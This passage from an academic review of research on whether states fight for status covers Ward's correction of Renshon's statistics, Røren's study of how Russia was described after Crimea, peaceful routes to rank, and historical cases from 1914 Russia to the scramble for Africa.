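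The original analysis controlled for this index linearly, which assumes that each extra unit of capability goes with the same change in rank. Ward finds that the relationship is not linear. When he allows for this, the apparent benefit of starting a militarized dispute disappears, and the benefit of winning one shrinks.

An example with thirty invented states shows how a control variable with the wrong functional form can create a false effect. In the example, fighting has no effect on rank, so within each group, states that start disputes have the same average change in rank as states that don't.

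| Strength | States that start a dispute | States that don't | Average change in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 2 | 8 | down 3 places |
| Middling | 8 | 2 | up 6 places |
| Strong | 2 | 8 | down 3 places |

The twelve states that start disputes rise by 3 places on average, because eight of them are middling states. The other eighteen fall by 2. If a researcher controls for strength with a straight line, the line is flat, because weak and strong states do equally badly. The control leaves the gap unchanged, so starting a dispute appears to raise a state by 5 places. If the researcher instead fits a curve or compares states within each strength group, the estimated effect falls to zero.

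Real data could easily contain a curve, because a state that already ranks first cannot rise any further, however strong it becomes.

Ward's result offers another answer to Barnhart's question. Starting a conflict may have looked almost as useful as winning one because the model showed a benefit from starting one that did not exist. The result also removes the statistical evidence that onlookers reward fighting for its own sake. The smaller gain after victory could still mean that winners take rank from losers, or that other governments have more reason to deal with a winner.

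Starting a conflict may still impress others despite the corrected result, because embassy data could miss a gain in esteem. Røren (2023), in *The Belligerent Bear*, argues that embassies are a poor measure of esteem. A state can rise in the diplomatic ranking by receiving aid or hosting an international organisation. Rich states keep embassies almost everywhere, so an American embassy is weak evidence of its host's standing. Barnhart asks whether even Germany's supposed success over Morocco would appear in such data.

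Renshon's replies to his reviewers came out in 2019, before Ward's article. Røren reports Ward's correction and mentions no reply to it. There is currently no good statistical evidence that starting a conflict raises a state's diplomatic rank.

### Mercer's case that prestige is an illusion

Jonathan Mercer argues in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017) that states should not expect to gain prestige even from victory. People give their own country credit for its victories, while foreign observers explain those victories away. A government can therefore feel that it has gained prestige when nobody abroad thinks more highly of it.

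Mercer tested this on the South African War of 1899–1902, in which Britain defeated two Boer republics. As Røren explains, Mercer focused on Britain's allies because they had the most reason to admire a British victory. If even they gave Britain no more prestige, its adversaries were unlikely to do so. Mercer concludes that the prestige Britain expected from the war was illusory.

His choice of observers makes sense, but his choice of war weakens the test. Most people would have expected the British Empire to defeat two small republics, and it took more than two years to do so. Even fair observers would have had little reason to think more highly of Britain afterward. The case therefore can't show whether the observers he studied would also explain away a surprising victory.

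Peers who are satisfied with the existing order also have an incentive not to recognise a state that is trying to rise, as Røren points out. This makes status harder to change than a reputation for resolve. But status is still real, because peers who withhold recognition to protect their own positions must think it is worth something.

### Russia after Crimea

Unlike Mercer, Røren studied observers who had little reason to give a state credit for fighting. He compared how American newspapers described Russia before and after it annexed Crimea and invaded eastern Ukraine in 2014. If American commentators began calling a long-standing adversary a great power, other observers might do the same.

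He expected the answer to depend on which group is judging. In his account, states seek status in particular "clubs", which may be formal organisations or loose categories such as the great powers. Each club has its own shared assumptions about what deserves prestige, so the same act can raise a state's standing in one club and lower it in another. For example, when Canada used its aircraft to carry American nuclear weapons, its standing rose in NATO but fell in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the Cold War blocs.

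Røren searched five large American newspapers from January 2010 to July 2019 for opinion pieces that used terms such as "great power", "superpower" and "empire". He found 11,158 pieces, of which 544 were relevant. For each relevant piece, he recorded which club it referred to, whether it placed Russia's rank in the past, present or future, how it compared Russia with the club, and which other states it associated with the club. He then judged which description of Russia dominated at different times.

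Before 2014, commentators mostly described Russia as a fallen superpower or a troublesome second-tier state. In 2010 the columnist George Will argued that Russia needed "psychotherapy" because it longed for its lost superpower status, and that a new nuclear arms treaty met this need. In 2013 Richard Haass, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the United States faced no great-power rival.

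During the crisis over Ukraine, commentators began writing about a revived Russian empire. Many ridiculed the idea at first, then worried that it was coming true. Others described Russia as a rival great power, and by the end of 2017 this was the dominant description. In March 2014, Senator John McCain called Russia "a gas station run by a corrupt, autocratic regime", but he later referred to great-power competition with Russia and China.

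Russia's material power explains little of the change. Among the eight states that Røren compares, Russia accounted for 3 per cent of economic output in both 2010 and 2016, and its share of capabilities on the CINC index fell from 7 to 6 per cent. Its share of military spending rose from 4 to 6 per cent, but he considers the overall shift too small to fully explain Russia's new recognition.

He concludes that Russia's actions in Ukraine were the immediate cause and that its 2015 intervention in Syria contributed. The timing makes this less certain. The new description became dominant more than three years after the annexation, around the time the Trump administration published a National Security Strategy announcing the return of great-power competition, which newspapers then discussed at length. Some later commentators may simply have been using the government's new vocabulary, which grouped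 Russia with a rapidly growing China. The strategy stated that Russia "seeks to restore its great power status", which doesn't quite acknowledge that Russia had succeeded.

The other two clubs responded differently. The other members of the Group of Eight (G-8), a club of leading economies, suspended Russia in March 2014, saying the annexation violated the group's principles. They kept Russia out even when President Trump proposed readmitting it in 2018 and 2020.

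Britain, France and the United States tried to shame Russia in the UN Security Council, which met fifteen times on Ukraine in 2014. The French ambassador predicted that Russia would gain Crimea and lose its credibility. But Russia kept its veto, and the other members still needed its cooperation. One diplomat told Røren that they would be "hammering Russia on Ukraine in the morning" and doing other council business in the afternoon.

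The Security Council provides the least evidence about whether war raises or lowers status, because its permanent seats are fixed. The clearest of the three results is Russia's loss of status in the G-8, where it lost its seat. Its gain in the great-power club consisted mostly of what newspapers wrote about it.

### Status or fear

Commentators can call a state a rival out of respect for its rank or out of fear. Much of what Røren quotes sounds like fear. The journalist Anne Applebaum urged the United States to strengthen the police forces of countries bordering the new Russian empire, and other writers called for a stronger nuclear deterrent. Status brings deference, but these writers wanted to resist Russia. Fear alone doesn't amount to status under O'Neill's definition.

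Røren could reply that this definition is too strict for the great-power club. He argues that its members value the effective use of force, so they can condemn an invasion and still conclude that the invader belongs among them. A state can also belong to a category without being liked. When President Biden met Vladimir Putin in 2021, he referred to their countries as "two great powers", a description President Obama had avoided for Russia. A government that wanted the United States to treat it as an equal would have had good reason to welcome the description.

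This is a fair defence of the claim that Russia gained recognition as a *member*, but it doesn't show that other states deferred to Russia more. The same newspaper articles could reflect a stronger reputation for resolve, because the annexation showed that Russia would use force to get its way in Ukraine. It would be clearer evidence of status if countries with no reason to fear Russia had begun to consult it more or to support its claims to a larger role, but American opinion pieces can't show that.

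### The 2022 invasion

Røren distinguishes Russia's quick annexation of Crimea, which caused few battle deaths, from its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's leaders expected to take Kyiv within days and failed. Røren thinks this ineffective use of force is unlikely to improve Russia's standing as a great power and may damage it.

Røren doesn't predict that Russia will drop out of the great-power club, however. Failure in Afghanistan contributed to the Soviet Union's loss of superpower status, but the United States remained a superpower after losing in Vietnam. Russia's nuclear weapons should also keep it from falling far below the great powers. He adds that first reactions are a poor guide, because commentators ridiculed Russia in 2014 and took years to describe it as an equal rival.

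This caution, though sensible, makes his theory hard to test on the later war. If Russia loses standing, he can cite its military failures, and if it keeps its standing, he can cite its weapons and how slowly opinions change. He would find it harder to explain a gain in standing from the failed invasion.

He also warns against generalising from Crimea. American commentators compared Russia with the Russian and Soviet empires, so a state without that history, such as Brazil or India, might gain nothing from a similar annexation. China entered the club without fighting.

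### Believing that fighting works

Leaders who believe that fighting raises their state's rank may go to war for status even if they are wrong, so the status explanation of war depends only on that belief. Such wars benefit the state overall only if fighting does raise its rank, and by enough to outweigh the losses.

The earlier example of two states competing for a province shows the difference. The territory was worth 100, and each state spent 75 because it expected victory to bring rank worth another 200. If victory brings no rank, each state gains territory worth 50 on average, which leaves it 25 worse off. But both still spend 75 as long as they believe victory will bring rank.

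Researchers can study the belief that fighting raises a state's standing without settling whether it is true. Peter Viggo Jakobsen, Jens Ringsmose and Håkon Lunde Saxi studied it in Denmark, which supported American military operations in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria. They asked whether Danish decision-makers judged success in a way that showed an interest in prestige, and left open whether the support had brought Denmark any.

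Governments speak as though their rank depends on how they respond to force. Renshon's *Introduction* quotes a 1913 memo by the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who thought Russia could hardly stand by during an Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia "without an enormous loss of prestige". The remark is better evidence than a public speech because he was assessing another government rather than justifying his own. But expecting a state to lose rank by standing aside is different from believing that it would gain rank by attacking.

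In Levy and colleagues, Powers asks why states would keep acting as though war raised their status if it didn't. One answer, which Mercer's argument suggests, is that leaders mistake their own country's pride for admiration abroad. Slow and mixed reactions, like those to Crimea, would make the mistake harder to notice. After 2014, a Russian official could have cited American articles about Russia as a great-power rival to show that the policy had worked, and a critic could have cited Russia's suspension from the G-8 to show that it hadn't.

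## Why some states seek rank without fighting

Leaders who believe that victory would raise their country's rank may still be able to raise it without fighting. France received a permanent seat on the UN Security Council after the Second World War, even though Germany had occupied it for most of the war. Paul and colleagues attribute this to how the existing great powers treated France, not to its material strength.

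The status explanation of war assumes that peaceful ways of gaining rank are unavailable or do not raise a state's rank enough. Testing that assumption requires knowing which peaceful ways exist and when states use them.

### Imitating, competing or excelling elsewhere

In *Status Seekers*, Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko (2010) apply social identity theory, from psychology, to states. The theory holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Larson and Shevchenko describe three strategies for gaining rank.

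A state can imitate the states above it in the hope that they will admit it to their club, a strategy known in the theory as social mobility. This makes sense when the club accepts newcomers that meet its standards. One case in Larson and Shevchenko's *Quest for Status* is Catherine the Great's attempt to westernise Russia in the eighteenth century.

A state that is excluded from the higher-ranking group may turn to social competition, especially if it thinks the ranking is unjust or open to change. It then tries to match or overtake the leading states in things that already bring rank, such as arms and territory. *Prestige Matters*, Larson and Shevchenko's policy brief for International Security, gives an example from the 1990s. The Clinton administration required China and Russia to make further progress towards democracy and free markets before they could join bodies such as the World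 Trade Organization and the Group of Seven. Both countries had already made reforms and resented their continued exclusion. China conducted missile tests in the Taiwan Strait, and Russia tried to form a diplomatic alliance against the United States.

Social creativity means seeking esteem for something other than what the leading states are esteemed for. A review from Air University Press describes it as turning a potentially negative trait into a positive one. It suits a state that cannot join the leading states and sees that their position is secure. For example, after its missile tests alarmed Asia without raising its rank, China sponsored talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, took part in regional organisations and proposed a free-trade area with Southeast Asia.

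Each strategy succeeds only if higher-ranked states accept the claim. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Russia shared intelligence with the United States, accepted American bases in Central Asia and gave up a listening post in Cuba, presenting itself as an equal partner against terrorism. The Bush administration invaded Iraq without consulting Russia and supported revolutions in countries neighbouring Russia. Larson and Shevchenko see Russia's 2008 incursion into Georgia as partly an attempt to show that it mattered again in world affairs. They credit President Obama's more respectful policies with later cooperation on Iran and Afghanistan.

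The sequence fits their theory, but other motives could have produced it. Russia wanted the Taliban defeated for its own security, and trade agreements brought China money as well as esteem. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, four years after the brief appeared, so if respect did improve Russia's behaviour, the improvement did not last.

### Ward's objection

Steven Ward argues that Larson and Shevchenko misapplied the psychology. He develops the point in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues 2019), which contains reviews of his book *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* and his reply.

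In social identity theory, a closed boundary stops an individual from leaving a low-ranked group for a higher one. Anne Clunan, one of the reviewers, cites Germans who thought Britain ranked above Germany but could not become British. Such people can improve their standing only by improving their group's. They may compete on the existing measures of status or promote new ones, depending mainly on whether they think they can change the ranking.

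Larson and Shevchenko write about a different closed boundary, the one between a *state* and a club of states. Ward's *Lost in Translation* (2017) concludes that the psychological theory, properly understood, offers little insight into what happens when a club keeps refusing a state. The theory instead predicts geopolitical competition when the participants treat militarily or politically important resources as signs of rank and leaders believe they can change who ranks where.

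The timing of two cases supports his argument. In the 1890s Germany began *Weltpolitik*, a drive to raise its status with battleships and a larger empire, and Japan began building an empire of its own. Elites in both countries concluded only much later that the leading powers would never accept them as equals. Exclusion therefore cannot explain why they started competing, though it might explain why they became more extreme.

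Clunan replies that social identity theory already explains challenges to the existing order, because it holds that people are most likely to compete when a ranking seems both unstable and illegitimate, whether or not anyone has snubbed them. Ward accepts that these beliefs are enough to explain a bid for higher rank within the existing order, but he wants to explain why a state would try to overturn an order in which it is doing well.

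### How exclusion helps hardliners

Ward's explanation is "status immobility", the belief that the existing order blocks a state's ambitions and that the state cannot overcome this by working within it. A state that wants more colonies may still accept the rules by which the great powers deal with one another. If its elites decide those rules will never allow it equal rank, they have less reason to respect them.

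Ward calls the resulting policy "rejection". Its supporters want to protest against the order, weaken it or leave it. They are not trying to persuade the leading states to recognise them, because they no longer think that possible.

Exclusion also helps hardliners in debates at home. Moderates have to defend cooperation with states that seem to treat their country unfairly, while hardliners can point to each new refusal as proof that they were right. Ward describes three ways this can change policy. Leaders may accept the hardliners' view, they may adopt harder policies to stay in power, or hardliners may replace them.

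Ward's example is Japan's withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933, after the League refused to accept Japan's justification for its intervention in Manchuria. Japan gained nothing concrete by leaving, which makes rejection a more plausible explanation than a calculation of interests. But leaving an organisation is different from starting a war, and Ward offers only suggestive evidence that the withdrawal strengthened hardliners in later debates.

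An experiment that Clunan cites against Ward also gives Ward some support. Members of low-status groups generally preferred responses that stayed within the rules, but talented people facing a completely closed high-status group favoured breaking them, especially by acting together. A rising power that believes its rivals will never accept it is in a similar position, although a government risks much more than a laboratory volunteer.

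Clunan's stronger evidence is Russia in the mid-1990s. She argues that former doves and centrists turned against cooperation with the West because their own leaders had failed to act like the leaders of a great power, and that hardliners were not central to the shift. Ward replies that his theory concerns rising states, not declining ones, and that foreign actions such as NATO's interventions in the Balkans may also have mattered. Even so, the Russian case shows that a government can lose the domestic argument over rank without a strong hardline party.

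In the later *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, Ward (2019) moves further from treating a state as if it were one person and examines how individuals with different interests and temperaments respond to anxiety about their country's rank. Some identify with a different group, some want to emulate the leading states, some want to transform the ranking, and others reject it. On this account, one snub can produce all four responses in the same country, and which one becomes policy depends on who holds power.

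### Conspicuous consumption by states

The economist Thorstein Veblen used the term "conspicuous consumption" for buying expensive things to show that one can afford them. The political scientist Lilach Gilady applies the idea to states in *The Price of Prestige*. Beaumont's *Rational Illusions* (2025) cites her work on global mega-events and big science projects, and mentions governments that acquire aircraft carriers and leave them to rust in port.

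Small states cannot hope to win rank by war against large ones, so they have good reason to seek it through peaceful displays such as foreign aid. Benjamin de Carvalho and Iver Neumann explain Norway's humanitarian aid and its unusually wide and expensive foreign policy as a search for status. If other governments admire generosity, Norway can rise in their esteem without threatening anyone.

Beaumont points out that scholars in this field often infer a status motive because they can find no good material reason for a policy, so they may be overlooking some other reason. The inference is fairly safe for a warship that never sails, but less so for Norwegian aid, which voters may support because they think it is right.

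He also argues that governments can compete in rankings that hardly anyone abroad recognises. The British government called itself a leader in nuclear disarmament while it was acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. Few other countries accepted the claim, but it helped the government justify the weapons to supporters who disliked them. Such a ranking is not status in O'Neill's sense, because the wider group does not share the belief that the country ranks highly. It may still satisfy citizens who might otherwise demand more dangerous ways to raise the country's rank.

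### Does a carrier replace a war or prepare for one?

Buying an aircraft carrier for rank could make war less likely by giving a government the respect it might otherwise seek in battle. But the carrier is also a weapon, and Clunan notes that many traditional signs of high rank, such as battleships and nuclear weapons, add to a state's military capabilities.

The earlier bargaining model shows how these effects can work against each other. In one example, onlookers' admiration for fighting was worth 0.25 to state A, and war cost each side 0.10, so no division of the prize satisfied both. Suppose A buys a carrier, and onlookers respect A so much for owning it that fighting would add only 0.15. The total cost of war, 0.20, now exceeds this gain, so the two sides can settle. But if the carrier also cuts A's cost of fighting from 0.10 to 0.04, the total cost falls to 0.14, which is less than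 0.15, and they cannot settle.

A Moon landing can earn respect with less effect on the cost of a war, although a rocket that launches satellites can also carry warheads. The best evidence of a carrier's purpose is what the navy buys next. A government that wants a carrier only for display can stop there, but one that expects to use it also needs aircraft, escorts and trained pilots. A rival may not wait to find out, because it faces the same status dilemma that Arden did when Boren bought its flagship.

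The displays that states find impressive can also change. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that states may come to compete over green energy if it becomes associated with things they already admire. That competition would produce useful power stations without strengthening anyone's army. But Freedman is describing what could happen, and states would still need a reason to admire solar farms as much as naval fleets.

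### Defending a rank that others threaten

States trying to keep their rank also have to choose between peaceful and hostile responses. Canada and Denmark faced this choice when President Trump talked of making Canada the 51st American state and acquiring Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. Wu (2026), in *Status preservation vis-à-vis hegemonic misrecognition*, studies how both countries tried to protect their standing without giving in to American coercion.

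Wu identifies four strategies. The allies can display the status they claim, reassert the norms they share with their group, take a wider part in international affairs, and accommodate the United States on selected points. The first three are partly aimed at other states, which can still recognize an ally's status even if the United States stops doing so.

These cases show that states can seek rank without fighting, but not that they prefer to do so. Neither Canada nor Denmark could have won a war against the United States, so both would have avoided one however much they cared about rank.

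*Political Polarization and Responses to Status Threats in Great Power Politics* (2026), a conference paper, argues that a great power losing status can either reassert itself through new achievements or retaliate against its rival. Reassertion takes resources, which a government can raise more easily when the parties agree. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American politicians of both parties supported the space race. The paper argues that today's polarisation leaves the United States with retaliation as its only feasible response to China's technological rise.

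"Only" seems too strong. In 2022 a polarised Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with votes from both parties, to subsidise American chipmaking. The two periods also differ in many other ways, including how closely the American economy is tied to its rival's. The paper's survey experiment is a better way to isolate the effect of polarisation, though supporting retaliation in a survey is very different from deciding to fight.

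### Saying in advance which states will fight

A theory of status-seeking can explain why a state fights or shows restraint only if it predicts beforehand which to expect. Otherwise, a scholar can attribute a war to resentment over rank if a state that feels slighted starts one, or credit social creativity if the state hosts a peace conference instead.

MacDonald and Parent identify the source of this problem in their 2021 review of four books on status, including those by Ward, Renshon, and Larson and Shevchenko. They find the books' proposed causal pathways promising but often in tension. They also complain, in a passage that Beaumont quotes, that scholars disagree about whether states win admiration for impressive means or for virtuous ends. Without an answer, nobody can predict whether a state seeking rank will buy warships or give aid.

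A researcher can meet this criticism by recording certain conditions before a crisis begins. Fighting is the likelier route when more of the following hold:

1. **The state's peers admire force.** The researcher can check which achievements members of a club mention when they admit or praise a state. A club that rewards conquest gives an ambitious state a reason to fight, while one that rewards mediation does not.
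2. **Leaders think they can change the ranking by force.** Internal assessments should name an opponent that they expect to defeat and whose defeat would impress others.
3. **The club has refused the state for a reason it cannot change.** A government can finish a market reform, but Japan could not change the race of its people, which Clunan thinks helped keep it out of the great-power club.
4. **Moderates are losing the domestic argument.** They may lose office, or keep it by adopting their opponents' policies. Polarisation may add to the danger if it prevents the government from paying for a peaceful alternative.
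5. **The state's power is falling.** *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) argues that whether a state is rising or declining affects the risks it will take for status, and uses this to explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China. Ward's theory, by contrast, concerns rising powers, so a researcher who draws on both must decide beforehand which direction of change should make a particular state more dangerous.

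## Historical cases that test the two motives

Historical cases can sometimes show what leaders wrote before a crisis, which opponents they chose, and what they would have accepted instead of a fight. Statistics on embassies and disputes don't include this evidence. Research on status has relied most on German policy before the First World War, Russia's decision in July 1914, Japan's war with China in 1894–95, and the first European conquests in the scramble for Africa.

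### Germany, Morocco and the naval race

Germany began *Weltpolitik* in 1897. In 1905 it objected to French plans for Morocco and demanded an international conference, which met at Algeciras in Spain the next year. In 1911, after French troops entered Fez, Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir. Britain backed France both times, and Germany settled without fighting.

Renshon reads the two crises as bargaining over status. In his account, as summarised by Barnhart in Levy and colleagues, German diplomats at Algeciras wanted to force the other governments "to take account of Germany" rather than to gain immediate influence in Africa. The battleships were likewise meant to press Britain into giving up status that it would not otherwise concede. A say over African affairs was a mark of the highest rank at the time, so a government could demand recognition over Morocco even if it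 did not want the territory.

A security motive could explain Germany's quarrel with France over Morocco just as well. Britain and France had settled their colonial disputes in 1904, and Germany had reason to show France that British friendship was worthless. Concern for a reputation for resolve would also fit. Renshon describes Germany's message as being that its rights "could not be trampled on", and a government worried about what France would try next might have sent the same message.

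Germany's intended audience fits both readings. Barnhart notes that German leaders wanted to publicise any concessions, but she thinks this audience was almost entirely Britain and France, which were both Germany's peers and its possible enemies. The demand for a conference is better evidence of a status motive, because a seat at one is a form of recognition and does little to build a reputation for resolve. But a conference that isolated France would also have served German security.

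Levy complicates the status explanation by pointing out that in 1911–12 Germany found it could not seriously challenge Britain at sea and gave up the naval race without asking for anything in return. It moved money back to the army and reached a temporary détente with Britain. Levy says one could accept that status drove *Weltpolitik* and still argue that the period shows a great power "unwilling to fight for status".

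*Weltpolitik* is hard to treat as a simple case of war for status. Germany seems to have wanted higher status but would not keep paying for it once it became too expensive. When the navy and the army competed for money, the army won, which suggests that security on the continent mattered more. Germany did risk war twice over Morocco, so its leaders were willing to threaten a fight for status. Levy has little doubt that *Weltpolitik* and the naval race contributed to the First World War, but he calls the connection complicated.

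### Russia in July 1914

On 23 July 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum, and the next day Russia's ministers met to decide how to respond. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned its "historic mission" of protecting the Slavs in the Balkans, other governments would consider it "a decadent State" and it "would henceforth have to take second place among the Powers".

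Renshon, drawing on other evidence as well, concludes that Russian leaders saw the conflict as mostly about status, because the material stakes were extremely low. Levy and Mulligan argue instead that the leaders feared concessions would damage Russia's reputation for resolve, reduce its influence in the Balkans and shift the balance of power against it. They point to the report that Sazonov sent the tsar a day after the meeting. According to Levy, Sazonov wrote little in it about status or honour. He gave Russia's "sole aim" as preventing Austrian hegemony in the Balkans, and warned of a serious threat to the European balance of power.

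Sazonov was speaking in confidence both times, so we can't choose between the two statements by preferring private ones to public ones. He may have given each listener the argument he thought would persuade them. The report still weakens Renshon's reading, because if Sazonov had cared mostly about rank, he would have had little reason to leave it out when writing to a monarch.

Even the warning about second place could reflect either motive. A state that others consider decadent may lose allies and face new demands, so a minister concerned only with security would also fear that label. Russia had given way in 1909 over Austria-Hungary's 1908 annexation of Bosnia, and a second retreat would have damaged both its rank and its reputation for resolve. Russia also claimed to be Serbia's protector, so standing aside would have counted as backing down.

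Russia's motive would be easier to identify if it had received an offer that separated rank from Serbia's fate. For example, the other powers could have invited Russia to preside over a grand conference on the Balkans, on condition that Austria-Hungary could first do as it liked with Serbia. Russia might have been tempted if it wanted rank, but would have refused if it feared Austrian control of the Balkans. Without such an offer, Levy and Mulligan's case is better documented but not conclusive.

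### Japan's war with China

Japan and China went to war in 1894 over influence in Korea, and Japan won within a year. Greve and Levy argue that Japan was competing in two hierarchies at once: the East Asian order, in which China ranked first, and the group of European powers with worldwide interests, which mattered more to Japan. They argue that Japan fought China mainly to gain recognition as a great power from distant governments, an account Levy also outlines in Levy and colleagues.

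Japan's choice of opponent fits this account. China had a higher traditional rank than Japan but weaker modern forces, which makes it the kind of target Renshon expects a dissatisfied state to choose. But Korea is also the part of the Asian mainland closest to Japan, so a Japanese government that cared only about security would have wanted to keep China or Russia from controlling it. Concern for a reputation for resolve explains less, because Japan was pressing its own claim more than resisting another state's.

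Greve and Levy add status to power transition theory as part of what makes a rising state dissatisfied with the existing order, rather than treating it as an alternative to power. They define dissatisfaction as the gap between the benefits a state receives from the international system and those it believes it deserves. Those benefits could include territory and trade as well as rank, so evidence that Japan was dissatisfied does not by itself show that it wanted status.

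A treaty with Britain also counts against a simple status explanation of the war. In July 1894, days before the fighting began, Britain signed away its right to try British subjects in its own courts in Japan. European states insisted on that right in countries they did not accept as equals, so Japan had already won an important form of recognition by negotiation when it went to war. This makes it harder to argue that Japan fought because peaceful routes to recognition were closed, although Greve and Levy could correctly reply that legal equality is far short of great-power rank.

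### The first conquests in Africa

The best documentary evidence of a status motive comes from the 1880s. Before 1881, France and Britain together held less than 4 per cent of Africa, but within about three decades European states held roughly 95 per cent. In *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression*, Barnhart (2014) argues that France and Germany began the race for territory because recent events had called their rank into question. She chose imperial conquest as a hard test for the theory because scholars often explain it by material gain.

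France was humiliated in 1870–71, when Prussia defeated it and took the provinces of Alsace and Lorraine. The French public wanted them back, but the country's leaders thought Germany had become too strong to fight. In January 1881 the French ambassador in Berlin urged his foreign minister to act in Tunisia instead, writing that "Europe is watching us to judge if we are still something". In March a senior diplomat, Baron de Courcel, persuaded the powerful politician Léon Gambetta by appealing to French honour and standing. According to Courcel's memoirs, neither trade nor finance came up. In April, 36,000 French troops landed in Tunisia. Gambetta then wrote privately to the prime minister, Jules Ferry, that "France is becoming a Great Power again."

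Barnhart finds the other explanations for France's invasion of Tunisia weak. Tunisia was nearly bankrupt, and France took on its debts. The French companies with the largest investments there do not appear to have asked for an invasion. Troops in North Africa could not defend France against Germany. Ferry's government fell soon after the invasion.

Concern for a reputation for resolve also explains little, because Germany and Britain had both offered France a free hand in Tunisia in 1878. France could not show that it would stand up to its strongest rivals by taking something they had invited it to take. The security explanation is harder to dismiss. Tunisia borders Algeria, which France already ruled, and Italy was competing for influence in Tunisia, where it had paid more than four times the asking price for a railway. Barnhart emphasises French fears that a lower-ranked state would gain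 status first, but France also had reason not to want a rival next to its most important colony.

The next French annexation is a cleaner test. The explorer Pierre de Brazza had brought home a treaty in which the ruler Makoko ceded land in the Congo, but the French government had shown no interest. In the summer of 1882 the French parliament refused to join a military expedition to Egypt, and Britain occupied the country alone. As late as September, de Brazza doubted that his government would do anything with his treaty. In October Britain asked to renegotiate influence in Egypt on terms that left France with no role, and within weeks France ratified de Brazza's treaty. The government knew almost nothing about the land it was acquiring. Neither the treaty nor the territory had changed since September, so the loss of Egypt most plausibly explains why the government changed its mind.

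Bismarck took his first colony after a slight rather than a defeat. In February 1883 he asked whether Britain would protect a German trader at Angra Pequeña, in what is now Namibia, and said he would be happy if it did. Britain took nine months to answer officially that it had no claim to the place, but that any other state's claim would infringe its "legitimate rights". Bismarck sent a sharp reply in December and heard nothing back. In April 1884 he ordered the port annexed, and soon afterwards he took Togo and Cameroon.

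His earlier request showed that he was willing to let Britain look after the land, which is good evidence that he did not want it. His reasons are less clear. In August 1884 he wrote to his ambassador in London that if Germany let its rights "sink into oblivion", it risked "falling into a position inferior to England". The phrase about an inferior position is about rank, but the warning about rights could also come from someone who cared about resolve and thought that rights lapse when nobody defends them.

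Bismarck's next move favours the status reading. Britain apologised, and its cabinet had already decided in June to let him have what he wanted in Africa. That should have satisfied a government that only wanted to show it would not back down. Bismarck nevertheless invited the powers to Berlin in November to discuss African affairs, and Barnhart regards Britain's willingness to attend as the recognition Bismarck wanted. Bismarck may also have had elections in mind. His letters mention the advantage to be gained from nationalist feeling, and he seems to have encouraged it by giving newspapers accounts of British arrogance.

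Blankenship (2016), in *Article Review 62*, finds most of this convincing but asks why France waited a decade before taking Tunisia. He also asks why Britain did not feel humiliated when Germany ignored its claim to "legitimate rights" and annexed the port. Britain apologised instead of retaliating. The second question is more damaging because a historian can find a humiliation before almost any conquest, unless a theory of humiliation specifies beforehand which events humiliate a government.

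### Aggression after lost territory

Barnhart later tested the idea on a much larger set of cases. She recorded whether states lost territory willingly or under coercion between 1816 and 2000, and whether they then tried to take territory by force or threat. *Supplementary Material for Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* describes the data, which are yearly observations of pairs of states between which expansion was plausible.

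| Had the first state lost territory under coercion in the previous 20 years? | Pair-years | Attempts to take the second state's territory | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 150,333 | 309 | 0.21% |
| Yes | 25,979 | 176 | 0.68% |

The rate of attempts to take land is about three times as high after a coerced loss of territory. Part of that difference arises because states that often fight over land are more likely both to lose it and to take it. When Barnhart compared each pair of states only with itself over time and controlled for other influences, the odds of an attempt were about 1.5 times as high after a coerced loss. Voluntary losses were not associated with higher odds, which counts against the idea that states were simply replacing lost land.

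She also checked whether coerced losses were associated with attempts to take territory in the years before the loss. They would be if both were signs of a turbulent period, but she found no such association.

A simpler comparison gave weaker results. It covered 35 cases in which the periods before and after a loss did not overlap with other losses or a world war. Attempts were 18.9 per cent more likely after the loss, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. For great powers the increase was 48 per cent and statistically significant, but it rests on only ten observations.

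The data help to answer Blankenship's question about the delay. Great powers took about twelve years on average to recover 95 per cent of their earlier capabilities. Their increased readiness to take territory was not statistically significant within five years of a loss, but was clear over twenty. Other causes could also have intervened over that longer period.

*The Consequences of Defeat* (Barnhart 2021) extends the finding from lost territory to lost wars. Recently defeated states start more disputes, both with the states that beat them and with third parties, than states that won, drew or stayed undefeated.

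### Why weak bystanders make a useful test

A state that attacks the country that defeated it may want revenge, its old territory or greater safety. Attacking a third party uninvolved in the defeat achieves none of these directly. If the third party is also weak, victory is little evidence of the attacker's strength or willingness to suffer losses, but the attacker does show that it still acts as great powers do.

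Barnhart classifies only 8 of the 126 attempts that major powers made after a coerced loss as revenge, or about 6 per cent. A share this low could arise by chance, because bystanders far outnumber victors. If a great power could plausibly attack twenty states, only one of which had taken its land, choosing at random would lead it to attack that one 5 per cent of the time. The data therefore show that defeated great powers did not especially seek revenge, but they don't show that these powers preferred to attack bystanders.

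The weakness of the targets is more informative. In 83 per cent of the attempts that followed a coerced loss, the attacker had at least three-quarters of the two states' combined capabilities. States that had recently lost territory were also more likely to win, and less likely to choose an opponent with a defensive alliance. *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* proposes that humiliation makes people less sensitive to the costs of conflict, which would imply riskier choices. Both could be true of different people. In France, for example, the public wanted revenge on Germany, while the leaders chose to invade Tunisia, a much weaker target.

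Blankenship points out that easy conquests fit poorly with the usual theory of reputation, in which observers learn much about a state's resolve only from costly or unexpected acts. This is the best reason to read the pattern as evidence of a status motive, but it does not rule out a reputational one. If observers expect a beaten state to stay passive for a generation, they will learn even from an easy conquest that the state is ready to use force again. A defeated state may also worry about a reputation for weakness rather than irresolution.

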